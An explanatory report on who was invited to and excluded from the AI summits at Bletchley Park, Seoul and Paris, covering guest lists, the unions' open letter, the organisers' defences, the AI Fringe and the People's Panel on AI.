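# Were civil society, labor and the Global South shut out of the AI safety summits?

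## Who was invited to Bletchley Park, who protested, and how did the organisers answer?

At the AI summits, governments discuss advanced artificial intelligence with each other, the companies that build it, and selected researchers and campaigners. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea held the second in Seoul in May 2024, France the third in Paris in February 2025, and India the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. A fifth is due in Geneva in June 2027. Only the Bletchley meeting was officially called the "AI Safety Summit". At each summit so far, governments have endorsed a non-binding declaration of shared aims.

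Since the first AI safety summit, critics have complained that the wrong people were invited. They have done so on behalf of civil society (organisations that are neither government nor business, such as charities and rights groups), labor (trade unions and their federations), and the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific). They want these groups to have a say, which can mean attending the summit, helping to set its agenda beforehand, or helping to agree the final text. Attendance is by far the easiest of these for a host to grant, and a group can attend without having any part in the other two.

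### The guest list

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists confirmed attendees by organisation, without naming individuals. Besides the host, it has 120 entries: 27 governments, 7 multilateral bodies such as the United Nations and the OECD, 40 entries for industry, and 46 under the heading "academia and civil society". None of the entries is a trade union.

The heading that includes civil society is broad, and most of its forty-six entries are academic, though it has more entries than industry does.

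| Kind of body | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and their institutes | 18 | Oxford, Stanford, National University of Cordoba |
| Academies and research institutes | 7 | Royal Society, Alan Turing Institute, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Think tanks and policy research bodies | 10 | Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute, Brookings, RAND |
| AI safety organisations | 3 | Alignment Research Center, Centre for AI Safety, Future of Life Institute |
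| Rights and public-interest technology groups | 4 | Algorithmic Justice League, Centre for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla Foundation, Real ML |
| State and intergovernmental bodies | 2 | Advanced Research and Invention Agency, African Commission on Human and People's Rights |
| Funders | 1 | Open Philanthropy |
| Company research arms | 1 | Cohere for AI |

Some of this sorting is a judgement call. AI Now and the Future of Life Institute both campaign as well as do research. If they and the Ada Lovelace Institute were counted among the groups that press a public case, those groups would still make up only seven of the 46. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency is an odder entry because it is a British government funding agency. Its chair at the time, Matt Clifford, was a technology investor and one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit.

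In early October, Clifford wrote on X that there would be "around 100 attendees", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'*. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) later gave the figure as "approximately 150 representatives". Officials do not seem to have explained the difference, but the number of invited bodies accounts for most of it. One delegate from each of the 120 bodies on the list would bring the total above 100, and governments rarely send a minister alone. The later figure also covers both days, and the second day had its own invitation list. "About 100" was therefore a planning figure, which the organisers allowed to grow by half in a month.

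### The letter of 30 October

Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 signatories sent an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Its coordinators were the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 British unions with 5.5 million members; Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; and Open Rights Group, which works on privacy and free expression online. In the letter, which the TUC published in full, the signatories told Sunak that his summit had "marginalised" the workers and communities AI affects most, and called the involvement of civil society "selective and limited".

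The signatories also objected that the summit was a "closed door event". They said it focused on existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, when people were already losing jobs because of algorithmic decisions or being policed with discredited prediction software. They also criticised it for giving a platform to the corporations that build the most advanced systems and "now seek to shape the rules". They wanted affected communities to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at Bletchley and in the work that followed.

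That demand goes well beyond attendance. A last-minute invitation from Downing Street to the TUC on 31 October would have met only the smallest part of it, because the agenda was already fixed by then.

The TUC, one of the letter's organisers, described the signatories inconsistently. A single press release called them "organisations, experts and campaigners" and, a few lines later, more than 100 civil society organisations. The first description is the accurate one. In Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, its policy manager Abby Burke referred to "organisations and individuals", and the shopworkers' union used almost the same words in Usdaw's *Global Summit on AI Safety* (2023). According to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review*, most signatories were organisations, but the individuals included Tabitha Goldstaub, former chair of the government's advisory AI Council, and Neil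 Lawrence, professor of machine learning at Cambridge. The letter therefore had more than 100 signatories, but not necessarily more than 100 organisations.

British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI* makes a related mistake by listing the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, as a signatory of the letter. The co-organisers claimed only "individuals associated to" the institute as signatories, as Cantwell-Corn put it in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*. The mistake matters because the institute was on the guest list and had helped run the government's preparatory events, so its signature would have meant that one of the government's own partners had joined the protest. AI Now and Mozilla did sign the letter and were also on the guest list, which names the Mozilla Foundation. Their invitations fit the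 letter's phrase "selective and limited" better than Burke's charge that the government had "excluded" critical voices.

For unions, "excluded" is accurate. The signatories included the AFL-CIO, the main American federation, with 60 unions and 12.5 million workers; the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), with 45 million members; and the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC), with 191 million in 167 countries and territories. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* gives these figures, which overlap because national federations such as the TUC and the AFL-CIO also belong to the ITUC. Inviting the ITUC alone would therefore have given many of these workers a representative at the summit. UNI Global Union, the international federation for service workers, also signed, as did individual British unions including Unite, Unison, Prospect and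 the National Union of Journalists.

The TUC based its case for a place at the summit on what its members see at work. Kate Bell, its assistant general secretary, said AI was already helping to decide how people work, who gets hired and who gets fired. Her colleague Mary Towers told a public forum in London the day before the summit that employers were using AI for every function a human manager used to perform, from recruitment to assessment. Workers could then face decisions that ignored context and were hard to challenge, and a pace of work they could not keep up.

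Towers's preferred remedy was collective bargaining. A union and an employer can tailor an agreement to one sector or workplace and revise it quickly when the technology changes, which Parliament cannot do with a statute. Such agreements would cover the collection of workers' data, explanations of automated decisions, and human review. The TUC's claim is stronger than a plea for fairness because a union can learn of a harm from the people who suffer it and can sometimes bind the employer to fix it. Few of the think tanks on the guest list can do either.

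The summit's declared subject was frontier AI, the government's term for general-purpose models at or beyond the level of the best then available. Work was not on the formal agenda at all, as the Institute for the Future of Work's *AI as Co-Pilot* (2023) noted the day after the summit closed. Towers had tried to answer the objection that the TUC's concerns fell outside frontier AI in an interview with Sky News, which Newsio (2023) reposted. She said the TUC did not object to work on future risks, but to doing it "at the expense of dealing with existing harms". Whether the agenda was right is a separate dispute, but if the frontier focus was a reason to leave unions out, it was also a reason to leave out several bodies that were admitted, such as the trade association techUK, which had no closer connection with frontier models than the TUC had.

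Three months later, in February 2024, the government responded to its consultation on regulating AI. In a TUC (2024) statement, general secretary Paul Nowak accused ministers of "ducking this issue" by refusing employment-specific legislation, and again called for unions to have a part in making AI policy.

### How the organisers answered

The government does not appear to have replied to the letter directly. Its defence appears in Clifford's posts before the summit, documents officials released on the eve of the summit, and a parliamentary hearing a week later.

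Clifford's first argument, made in October, was that Bletchley Park is small and the meeting was meant to be tightly focused, so the guest list would be nothing like that of a UN climate conference and would require "very tough decisions". This is a fair answer to anyone who thought all 100 signatories should have come, but it does not explain why unions got no places. The organisers could have fitted in one union official, since they found room for some 50 more people than they had planned and gave the University of Oxford three separate entries on the list: the university itself, its Internet Institute and its Blavatnik School of Government.

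He also said that the companies were coming to face questions, and that the corporate guests would be limited to firms "building the most powerful models". He denied that the plan was to "pull up the drawbridge" against smaller competitors. On 8 November, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he rejected the charge of regulatory capture, meaning that an industry comes to control the rules that are supposed to restrain it. He told MPs that the summit's approach was that anyone building something unusually powerful should face unusual scrutiny. He said that a handful of very large corporations, rather than small firms, were having to open their models to government testers.

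This is a sound reason for inviting OpenAI or Google DeepMind, since nobody can question a company that is not there. But the published list does not match the rule. By Clifford's account, nine developers received invitations to the second day's session on testing models, while the list has 40 industry entries. The others include Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments; the defence company Helsing; the security firms Darktrace and Trail of Bits; Sony; Salesforce; and the investment and philanthropic group Omidyar. Some of them may have had useful things to contribute, but none was there as a builder of the most powerful models.

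The invitation to techUK is the hardest to defend. It is a trade association, which represents technology companies much as a union represents workers. Its chief executive, Julian David, described to Computer Weekly what had come up at "all the roundtables I was in". The organisers therefore had no objection in principle to representative bodies, but they invited one for the industry and none for its workforce.

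The organisers also argued that people who could not attend had already had a chance to speak. In the summary of pre-summit engagement under the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), officials conceded that attendance was limited but pointed to 24 events, most of them attended by ministers, that had involved "hundreds of individuals, businesses and society organisations". They called this engagement "truly inclusive". The partners were two learned academies (the British Academy and the Royal Society), two business networks (the Founders Forum and techUK), the British Standards Institution and the Alan Turing Institute. There were also roundtables for chief executives, venture capital firms and think tanks. The summary lists no union as a partner and no roundtable for unions, although individual trade unionists may have gone to some of the events.

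The timing is a bigger weakness. Britain published the summit's five objectives on 4 September and, by the government's own account, gathered outside views after that. The objectives covered frontier risk, international collaboration on it, what companies should do, joint research, and the good uses of safe AI. People at the events could comment on that agenda and influence the discussion, but they did not set the agenda. The summary records worries about jobs, bias and disinformation, with a note that it represents neither government policy nor a consensus. Consulting people on a plan already made is worth something, but the letter's signatories were entitled to find it insufficient.

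The organisers' last argument rested on the list of attendees. At the hearing, the Labour MP Dawn Butler suggested to the two witnesses that some organisations had felt left out. Emran Mian, a director general at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, agreed, but thought the reporting "slightly overdone". He said critics had set up a "massively oversold" opposition between civil society groups that worry about present harms and technical organisations that worry about extinction. The department had published the names of the civil society organisations that attended, and they did not all belong to one camp.

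Mian was right on that narrow point. The Algorithmic Justice League, known for exposing racial bias in facial recognition, is on the same list as the Centre for AI Safety. But the signatories probably hadn't seen the list when they wrote their protest. Judging by the update log of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* (2023), officials added it in the last round of changes, on or shortly before 31 October. The variety of opinion among the guests also doesn't answer the TUC's complaint, which was about who the guests were.

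No witness or MP at the hearing mentioned trade unions. Workers came up in passing when Clifford described a demonstration from the summit, in which a model gave less ambitious advice when the user's questions hinted at a working-class background. Worker representatives might have wanted to discuss this harm, but none were in the room when the organisers demonstrated it.

Later in the session Mian said the organisers had judged which countries, civil society organisations, academics, universities and companies should be part of the conversation, in order to bring in "expertise from all the different parts of the industry". This focus on expertise, more than the size of the building, is probably why unions were missing. The guest list did well on expertise but failed to provide the representation that the letter's signatories were asking for, on the principle that people who bear the consequences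 of a technology should have a part in governing it whether or not they can evaluate a model.

### The view from inside

The best test of the defence is what invited guests said, since they had nothing to gain by exaggerating exclusion. On the first day of the summit, a group of them issued a joint statement, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). Seven organisations signed it, including AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, along with five individuals from universities and think tanks. The signatories mostly called for binding regulation, but they added that "only a small subset" of civil society working on AI had been invited, that theirs were "the perspectives of a limited few", and that voices from outside the Global North were especially scarce.

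One signatory, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, is a British think tank that works on extreme risks, so the summit's agenda suited it well. Its signature supports Mian's remark that the two camps were never that far apart, and meant that he could not dismiss the complaint about invitations as coming from people who disliked the topic.

Amba Kak, who runs AI Now and was a guest on both days, told ministers and chief executives on the second day that she was "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room" (Kak 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*). She hoped that attendance at the summits in Korea and France would be very different. Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution, another guest, complained in Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* that the main discussions left out harms to data labellers, the low-profile workers who prepare the material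 used to train models.

All of these people wanted more influence for organisations like their own, which is a reason for some caution, but not everyone who agreed with them had that interest. Before the summit, the CBI, the employers' federation, had told its members in *How the UK can lead international collaboration in AI* to expect "a small number of civil society group leaders". Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, whose government was a guest, told Computer Weekly that she would like to see more trade union involvement in future.

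The accounts of those invited therefore support the claim that civil society's involvement was "selective and limited". The claim about workers holds without qualification. "Communities" fared nearly as badly. Some of the guests study or campaign on behalf of people who face automated decisions over welfare, policing or borders, but no organisation of such people is on the list. "Closed door" is also fair, because entry was by invitation and reporters could not attend the roundtables, although the government did publish summaries of them. The evidence does not support the stronger claim, made in some of the coverage and some of the organisers' own quotes, that the government had shut civil society out altogether.

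The charge that companies were there to shape the rules is harder to settle. Only governments, 28 of them together with the European Union, agreed to the main text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), so on paper Google had no more say over it than Amnesty International did. On the second day, world leaders, AI developers and a few people from civil society met, and by the chair's own account the "countries and companies participating" agreed to a plan for testing new models before release. The plan was voluntary, and it put obligations on the companies as well as giving them a voice, which is how Clifford defended it. But the companies were parties to the plan, while Kak, who was also in the room, was not.

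## Did the focus on frontier AI leave people out, and did the AI Fringe make up for it?

Clifford had defended his choice of companies by saying that the summit was "narrowly focused on frontier risk", Tech Monitor reported. His critics agreed that this focus had shaped the guest list, and they objected to that.

### How the subject selected the experts

Their argument starts from the word "safety", which has no agreed meaning. The UK government admitted this in its introduction to the summit, saying that AI safety could cover physical, psychological or economic harm on any scale, from one person to the whole world. It then narrowed the summit to two kinds of risk, mostly from frontier models: misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of human control.

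The people who know most about frontier models are the people who build them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), an account of British AI regulation, reports that Sunak acknowledged this in a speech shortly before the summit, noting that only the developers were testing these models and that even they did not fully understand them. A summit about frontier models therefore tends to invite people with that expertise, and the government said it wanted a small group "who have already done thinking in this area". The focus on frontier models also limited which harms the summit would cover. The government thought that other international bodies and each country's own policies were the best place to deal with bias, misinformation and mass automation, so a union worried about automation would find that its subject had been left to them.

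Helena Hollis, a social researcher at Connected by Data, said that if the question is what AI can do and how to develop it, "you are inherently only going to be inviting certain people to answer", Computer Weekly reported. Two of her colleagues, Tennison and Davies, argue in *Let's give people power over AI* that if everyone treats AI's creators as the only people who understand its impacts, the creators "get to set the terms for its deployment and regulation".

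Connected by Data had helped to organise the open letter, so its staff were hardly neutral, but academics outside the campaign made similar objections. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and society at University College London, told reporters that other priorities might include election misinformation, deepfake abuse, privacy and labor rights, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. He had already proposed testing AI systems by starting from the public's view of their effects, using the questions "Who will benefit? Who will bear the costs?", on which engineers at an AI company have no special authority. John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, dismissed the focus on existential risk as a "doomster" framing in comments published by the University of Oxford (2023).

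The vocabulary also came partly from the industry. In 2023 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft formed the Frontier Model Forum, and the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. Scientific American noted the similarity. Some critics saw a motive in the wording, including Burke of Open Rights Group, who said in Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government's AI Summit* that the companies had a "vested interest" in moving the discussion to "the theoretical future", away from harms their products were already causing. That motive is plausible but hard to prove, and the criticism doesn't depend on it. Kak spoke to ministers and chief executives at Bletchley about the data, computing power, talent and capital that a few companies had accumulated. A summit that relies on those companies for expertise adds to their power, whatever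 anyone intends.

The argument about expertise is weakest as an explanation of who was invited. The focus on frontier AI gave the organisers a reason to leave unions out, but it didn't oblige them to. They invited techUK and Palantir, so knowledge of frontier models cannot have been the real test. The government also named mass automation in its own introduction as a possible result of AI "both at the frontier and not", so unions had something to say about frontier AI even under the official definition.

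### What the roundtables covered

One good argument for the narrow scope was that it divided the work among international forums. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that British officials justified the focus on frontier AI by pointing to existing talks at the G7, the OECD and elsewhere, many of which dealt mainly with other aspects of AI.

The second argument was about the size of the stakes. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, responds to a *Nature* editorial that had told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It applies an ordinary principle of risk management, that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Both arguments justify a summit on frontier AI, but not keeping unions out of it.

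The organisers also replied that the summit had covered the harms its critics cared about. On the first day, guests split into eight roundtables, and the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) briefly summarises each one.

| Roundtable | Chair | A point from the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian minister | The latest models make attacks slightly easier for less skilled people |
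| Unpredictable advances | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | The promise of benefits is no reason to rush safety tests |
| Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singaporean minister | Current models pose no existential risk, but future ones might |
| Integration into society | Marietje Schaake, Stanford | Known models already threaten democracy, rights and equality |
| What developers should do | Michelle Donelan, British technology secretary | Company policies do not replace regulation |
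| What national policymakers should do | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI | Existing risks matter as well as emerging ones |
| What the international community should do | Tino Cuéllar, Carnegie Endowment | Cooperation should narrow global inequalities |
| What scientists should do | Angela McLean, British chief scientific adviser | Scientists need to hear from the public |

Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that each roundtable had opened with a presentation from the AI Safety Institute, the new government body for testing models. He denied reports that the organisers had excluded bias, and gave the example of a model that offered less ambitious advice to a user who seemed working class. He called bias a safety risk and said he rejected "the long-term/short-term dichotomy", since a year is a long time in AI. Mian supported this defence at the same hearing, complaining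 that some reporting before the summit had "massively oversold" the divide.

Much of the official record supports them. Schaake's group called known frontier models an "existential threat" to democracy, human rights and fairness. It also wanted governments to include a wide cross-section of citizens in bodies such as advisory boards. Teo's group, which discussed loss of control, was more cautious.

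The record is much thinner on bias and work. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme* listed bias among the risks for Schaake's roundtable, but the description printed with the summary omits it. The summary mentions bias only once, as a problem that AI might help to solve, and does not mention the demonstration about social class. The summaries give only a few bullet points per session, so this omission is no reason to doubt Clifford's account. But none of the eight summaries mentions jobs, workers or employers, as one would expect from a meeting with no unions at it. The nearest they come is a phrase about economic opportunities and another about skills.

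Clifford also conceded more than Mian did. He told the MPs that the summit had focused in particular on catastrophic risk, and that there would be "fierce international debate" over whether bias and unequal economic impact should count as safety issues. The UK government's summary as chair also recorded "a range of views" about which risks should come first, although participants noted that work on one kind of risk did not rule out work on the other.

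By the end of the week the critics had softened too. Tasioulas noted that the Bletchley Declaration extended "safety" to human rights and the UN's development goals, and hoped this was a tacit admission that the original framing had been too narrow. An article in The Conversation made the same point and called the earlier worries "somewhat misplaced", but still argued that ordinary people needed a say. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told PoliticsHome that the scope had widened slightly to include misinformation. He had also told Tech Monitor that testing models before release could both address hypothetical risks and protect people from present ones. The two sides ended up fairly close on which harms mattered. Although governments could still widen the declaration in its final drafts, it was by then too late to invite more people to the summit.

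Later thinking about frontier AI has weakened the original reason for a narrow guest list. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) still defines the frontier by capability, but its definition includes AI agents, teams of agents and robots, and it considers effects on individuals and organisations as well as on society. It attributes the risks partly to "depth of deployment" and says that the frontier moves with a system's tools, permissions and setting. If that is right, some of the evidence about frontier risk is in the hospitals and warehouses where these systems operate, and workers there may notice things that developers do not. Misuse has also become harder to dismiss as hypothetical, since even in 2023 Champagne's group reported that the best models gave attackers a little help. Both points favour including workers in a summit on frontier AI.

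### The AI Fringe

People without an invitation could attend the AI Fringe, a series of public events that ran from 30 October to 3 November 2023. Milltown Partners, a communications consultancy, organised it. Most of the talks took place at the British Library in London, with other events in cities including Bristol and Edinburgh. *AI Fringe* (Smith, 2023) reported that the events' stated aim was to give a platform to all communities, "including those historically underrepresented".

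The Fringe's first two days were about widening the conversation and defining safety in practice. The third covered biology, culture and climate; the fourth covered work, law and democracy; and the last covered what should happen next. Speakers at the session on work included the Conservative MP Chloe Smith and Wilson Wong of the CIPD, the professional body for human resources staff, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *AI Fringe Day 4* (2023). The DRCF (2023), through which four British regulators coordinate their work on digital services, also held a panel with officials responsible for competition, communications, finance and data protection. The government had left bias and automation largely to domestic policy, so these officials were useful people for the public to question.

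The AI Fringe's funding is harder to trace, because its final report named 24 partners without saying what any of them paid. They included Accenture, Barclays, Google DeepMind and Workday, which sells software for managing staff, as well as charities and research bodies such as Mozilla, the Open Data Institute and the Institute for the Future of Work. The AI company Faculty (2023) described itself as a "proud sponsor" in an invitation to a cocktail evening. Although the Fringe was meant to broaden the conversation, its partners included no trade union, the same gap as at the summit.

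In her speech on the first morning, published as *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*, Donelan called such events "absolutely crucial" for making sure that the voices of broader society were "heard loud and clear". But there was no formal way for those voices to reach the summit. The Fringe's organisers described it as "a separate event", and its timetable alone would have prevented it from shaping the agenda. The day on work coincided with the second day of the summit, and the final day came after the summit had closed.

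The official route was through four pre-summit workshops. Three of the hosts, the British Academy, techUK and the Alan Turing Institute, were also partners of the Fringe. According to the British Academy's *Joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, the academy's workshop was a private roundtable on 12 October whose results were meant to feed into the summit planning. The public events had no such channel to the organisers.

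There were informal channels too. Gina Neff, who ran the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge, wrote in her diary of the week that she went from a Fringe discussion to a party at Google DeepMind's headquarters, where Donelan gave a speech. An investor and DeepMind's head of policy later invited her to dinner with a small group of AI policy leaders who had been at the summit and the Fringe. Such gatherings can spread ideas widely, but these were open mainly to people the hosts already knew.

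### The People's Panel on AI

The Fringe's most serious attempt to include people outside those circles was the People's Panel on AI, which Connected by Data organised in six weeks. It was a deliberative panel, a small group of the public who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Connected by Data planned for 12 members (*People's Panel on AI*, 2023), but 11 took part. The Sortition Foundation, which runs civic lotteries, chose them at random within quotas to reflect the country's mix of ages, genders, ethnic groups, regions and levels of deprivation, and to include different levels of familiarity with AI. They included retired engineers, carers, civil servants and tearoom owners. The Mozilla Foundation was the main funder, with support from two Cambridge programmes.

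Over four days the members went to Fringe sessions, tried out AI tools, questioned experts and watched the summit's livestream, with professional facilitators running their discussions. On 3 November they presented seven recommendations, which Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, set out:

1. A global governing body for AI that includes citizens and impartial experts as well as governments, and works with the Global South on regulation.
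2. A British system of governance with citizens at the centre of decisions.
3. Efforts to raise awareness of AI's risks and opportunities in schools, homes and workplaces.
4. A safe transition for workers, with training that employers might help to fund.
5. A continuing national conversation about AI, in which the panel would have a permanent part.
6. Inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs.
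7. Transparency at all times, for example through a "black box" recorder for AI models, whose contents investigators could share after something went wrong.

Looking back on the week, the panel's members were glad that the Declaration had recognised the importance of safety. They wanted to hear more about current harms, particularly through social media, and about practical ways to deal with AI "as a possible weapon of mass destruction". Eleven people are too few to represent public opinion, but after a week on the subject they saw no need to choose between the two sets of risks, which supports Clifford's view of the dichotomy. They also handled the material well enough to undermine the idea that only technical experts could contribute.

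The People's Panel on AI had no influence on the summit because it reported the day after the summit closed, though a government official joined an expert session with the panel on 2 November. Schaake had told the summit on 1 November about calls to include randomly selected citizens in AI advisory bodies, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023). But the panel had not yet drawn up its recommendations, so those calls must have come from elsewhere.

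Two panel members did get to speak elsewhere, opening techUK's Digital Ethics Summit in December, and the panel met online each month into the new year. When the government responded to its consultation on AI regulation in February 2024, the Fringe's organisers were encouraged that the response covered some of the issues from their events, such as bias and data protection. Those issues were familiar long before the Fringe, so this is weak evidence of its influence. In March, after a discussion with panel members, Connected by Data still listed getting policymakers to take the recommendations seriously as a future challenge.

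An independent evaluator praised the project during the week for "pushing the boundaries of public deliberation", a judgement about the process rather than its results. The Ada Lovelace Institute paid for the evaluation. It also supported the panel, had a staff member on its advisory group and was on the UK government's guest list for Bletchley. This doesn't discredit the evaluator, but it means that the evaluation's funder was involved in both the summit and the alternative to it.

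A fringe event can do better than a summit at admitting the public, taking up subjects that the host has ruled out, and giving people time to learn. But nobody at the British Library could change the Bletchley summit's agenda or the text agreed there, or oblige a minister to respond. The panel was also no substitute for a union. A group chosen by lottery can resemble the public, but its members have no one to report back to and no power to bargain with an employer.

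In Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (February 2024), the organisers asked future summits to run a similar review in parallel, sponsors to pay for it, and decision-makers to treat the results as a key input. That would require the panel to report before the governments had agreed their text.

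## Did Seoul and Paris let more people in, and did that weaken the focus on safety?

The second summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, had "inclusivity" among its official themes, but its guest list was shorter than Bletchley's and companies made up a larger share of it. The Paris summit, nine months later, admitted far more people and had a separate track on the future of work, but the governments there said much less about the dangers of advanced AI. Some critics think the wider agenda crowded out safety, and one group of researchers wants a small core of countries and companies to take on that subject.

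### Seoul's short guest list

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit. On the first day, President Yoon Suk Yeol and Rishi Sunak chaired a video meeting of leaders, at which a few companies reported on their safety work since Bletchley. Ministers met in person the next day. The programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) listed one ministerial session on safety and another on "sustainability and resilience", which covered bias, disinformation, energy use and effects on the labor market. China was not invited to the leaders' session but sent an official to the ministers' meeting, according to The Korea Times' *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (2024).

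The UK government's participants list, published under the same title, has 18 entries for industry and nine for academia and civil society. At Bletchley, academia and civil society had been the larger group. Four of the nine are universities or research institutes, and the others include the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Carnegie Endowment and the Future of Life Institute. None of the nine is a trade union, although the ministers were due to discuss jobs. The leading AI developers did have a representative body there, the Frontier Model Forum.

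Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, write that Seoul brought together "the same 28 participants" as Bletchley. The official records contradict this. Their Bletchley count covers 27 countries and the European Union but leaves out Britain, the host. The Seoul participants list has only 20 governments, including both hosts, plus the European Commission. The confusion may come from the ministers' closing statement at Seoul, which 27 countries and the EU endorsed (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). Those 28 differ from the Bletchley 28 because they include Britain, Mexico and New Zealand but not Brazil, China or Ireland. Eight of the governments that endorsed the statement are not on the participants list, while China is on the list but did not endorse the statement, so even for governments,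 attending was separate from agreeing to the text.

Six Korean groups protested the day before the summit, including an association of progressive lawyers called Minbyun. Minbyun's *Statement of Korean Civil Society on the 2024 AI Seoul Summit* (2024) welcomed international work on AI's risks but accused the organisers of excluding civil society and of failing to publish how the meeting would run or who would take part. Groups that had criticised the Korean government's AI policies "were not even invited". The statement called for an open forum in place of "an elite club of a few developed countries". The Korean version is harsher than the English, saying the organisers undermined inclusion from the start rather than "inadvertently".

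The charge of "excluding civil society" was too sweeping, given the nine bodies on the list. The narrower complaint that Korean rights groups were left out holds up better. The only Korean entries among the nine are two universities, so no Korean rights group was there to challenge a ministry that, the protesters said, was resisting penalties in its own AI bill. The leaders in Seoul nevertheless promised to "actively include a wide range of international stakeholders" in future discussions. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported that promise alongside the protest over Bletchley.

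Companies had two documents of their own to sign, the more important being the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen developers from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to them, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each promised to publish a framework before the Paris summit explaining how it would measure the risks of its frontier models and at what threshold a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable". If a company could not keep a risk below its threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Fourteen companies, including eight of those 16, signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), a looser promise about responsible development, innovation and access.

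Unions and rights groups had nothing equivalent, partly because the commitments concerned things only developers can do, such as withholding a model. But these groups could have helped decide which risks are intolerable, or check whether the companies kept their word. The companies kept the decision about intolerable risks for themselves, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments. Ministers said they would work with civil society, companies and academics to identify thresholds for severe risk, but gave no outside group a defined role. The government's press release included praise from several non-profits for what the companies had signed. In the same release, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the summits' scientific report on AI safety, said the voluntary promises would need regulation alongside them.

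### A thousand guests in Paris

France held the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The closing statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), refers to participants from over 100 countries. According to a briefing in IEU Monitoring (2025), there were more than a thousand guests from companies and civil society, compared with some 150 representatives of all kinds at Bletchley. Entry was still by invitation. The briefing also reported that France chose people partly for "their commitment to the action promoted by the Summit", which may have made it harder for critics to get in.

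The French organisers had also opened up the preparations by setting up working groups on several tracks, including the future of work, and a steering committee with members from outside government. This gave outsiders a way to contribute to the agenda months in advance, which the AI Fringe had never offered. It is less clear how much influence they had. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes the committee and working groups as having "variable impact" and says that access to the main summit was restricted. Its four authors work for organisations that want more influence at summits, though they credit Paris with creating more space than Bletchley had.

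Unions had a larger role in Paris than at either earlier summit. Christy Hoffman, who leads UNI Global Union, spoke on the main stage beside the heads of Airbus, the recruitment company Adecco and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency in which unions and employers sit alongside governments. The programme also included a UNI-backed project for African technology workers, represented by Sonia Kgomo, a former Facebook content moderator. Even so, UNI Global Union's *UNI GS to AI Action Summit* (2025) called Hoffman "one of the few Summit participants speaking directly on behalf of workers".

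Most of the other union speakers were across town, at a labor ministry conference on the first day of the summit. The programme, the French Ministry of Labour's *L'IA & le monde du travail* (2025), lists officials of the ITUC, the ETUC and five French confederations, along with ministers and employers' federations. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) says it held another event that day with its French counterpart to bring in unions, employers and other organised groups. At a "counter-summit" for people who rejected the official one, unions denounced AI's effects on work, according to VOA's *On sidelines of AI Summit in Paris, unions denounce its harmful effects* (2025).

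Groups could speak at these events without helping to plan the summit. The organisers had asked the CGT, one of France's main union confederations, for a written contribution. In it, the CGT (2025) regretted that nobody had formally asked French, European or international unions to help plan the summit, even its track on work, except through a standing French committee on international labor issues. The Euronews article *Major trade union group calls on Macron and AI Summit* (Davies, 2025) reported that the ETUC made a similar point in an open letter to President Emmanuel Macron on the opening day. The ETUC wanted governments to regulate AI at work and give unions better representation at future summits.

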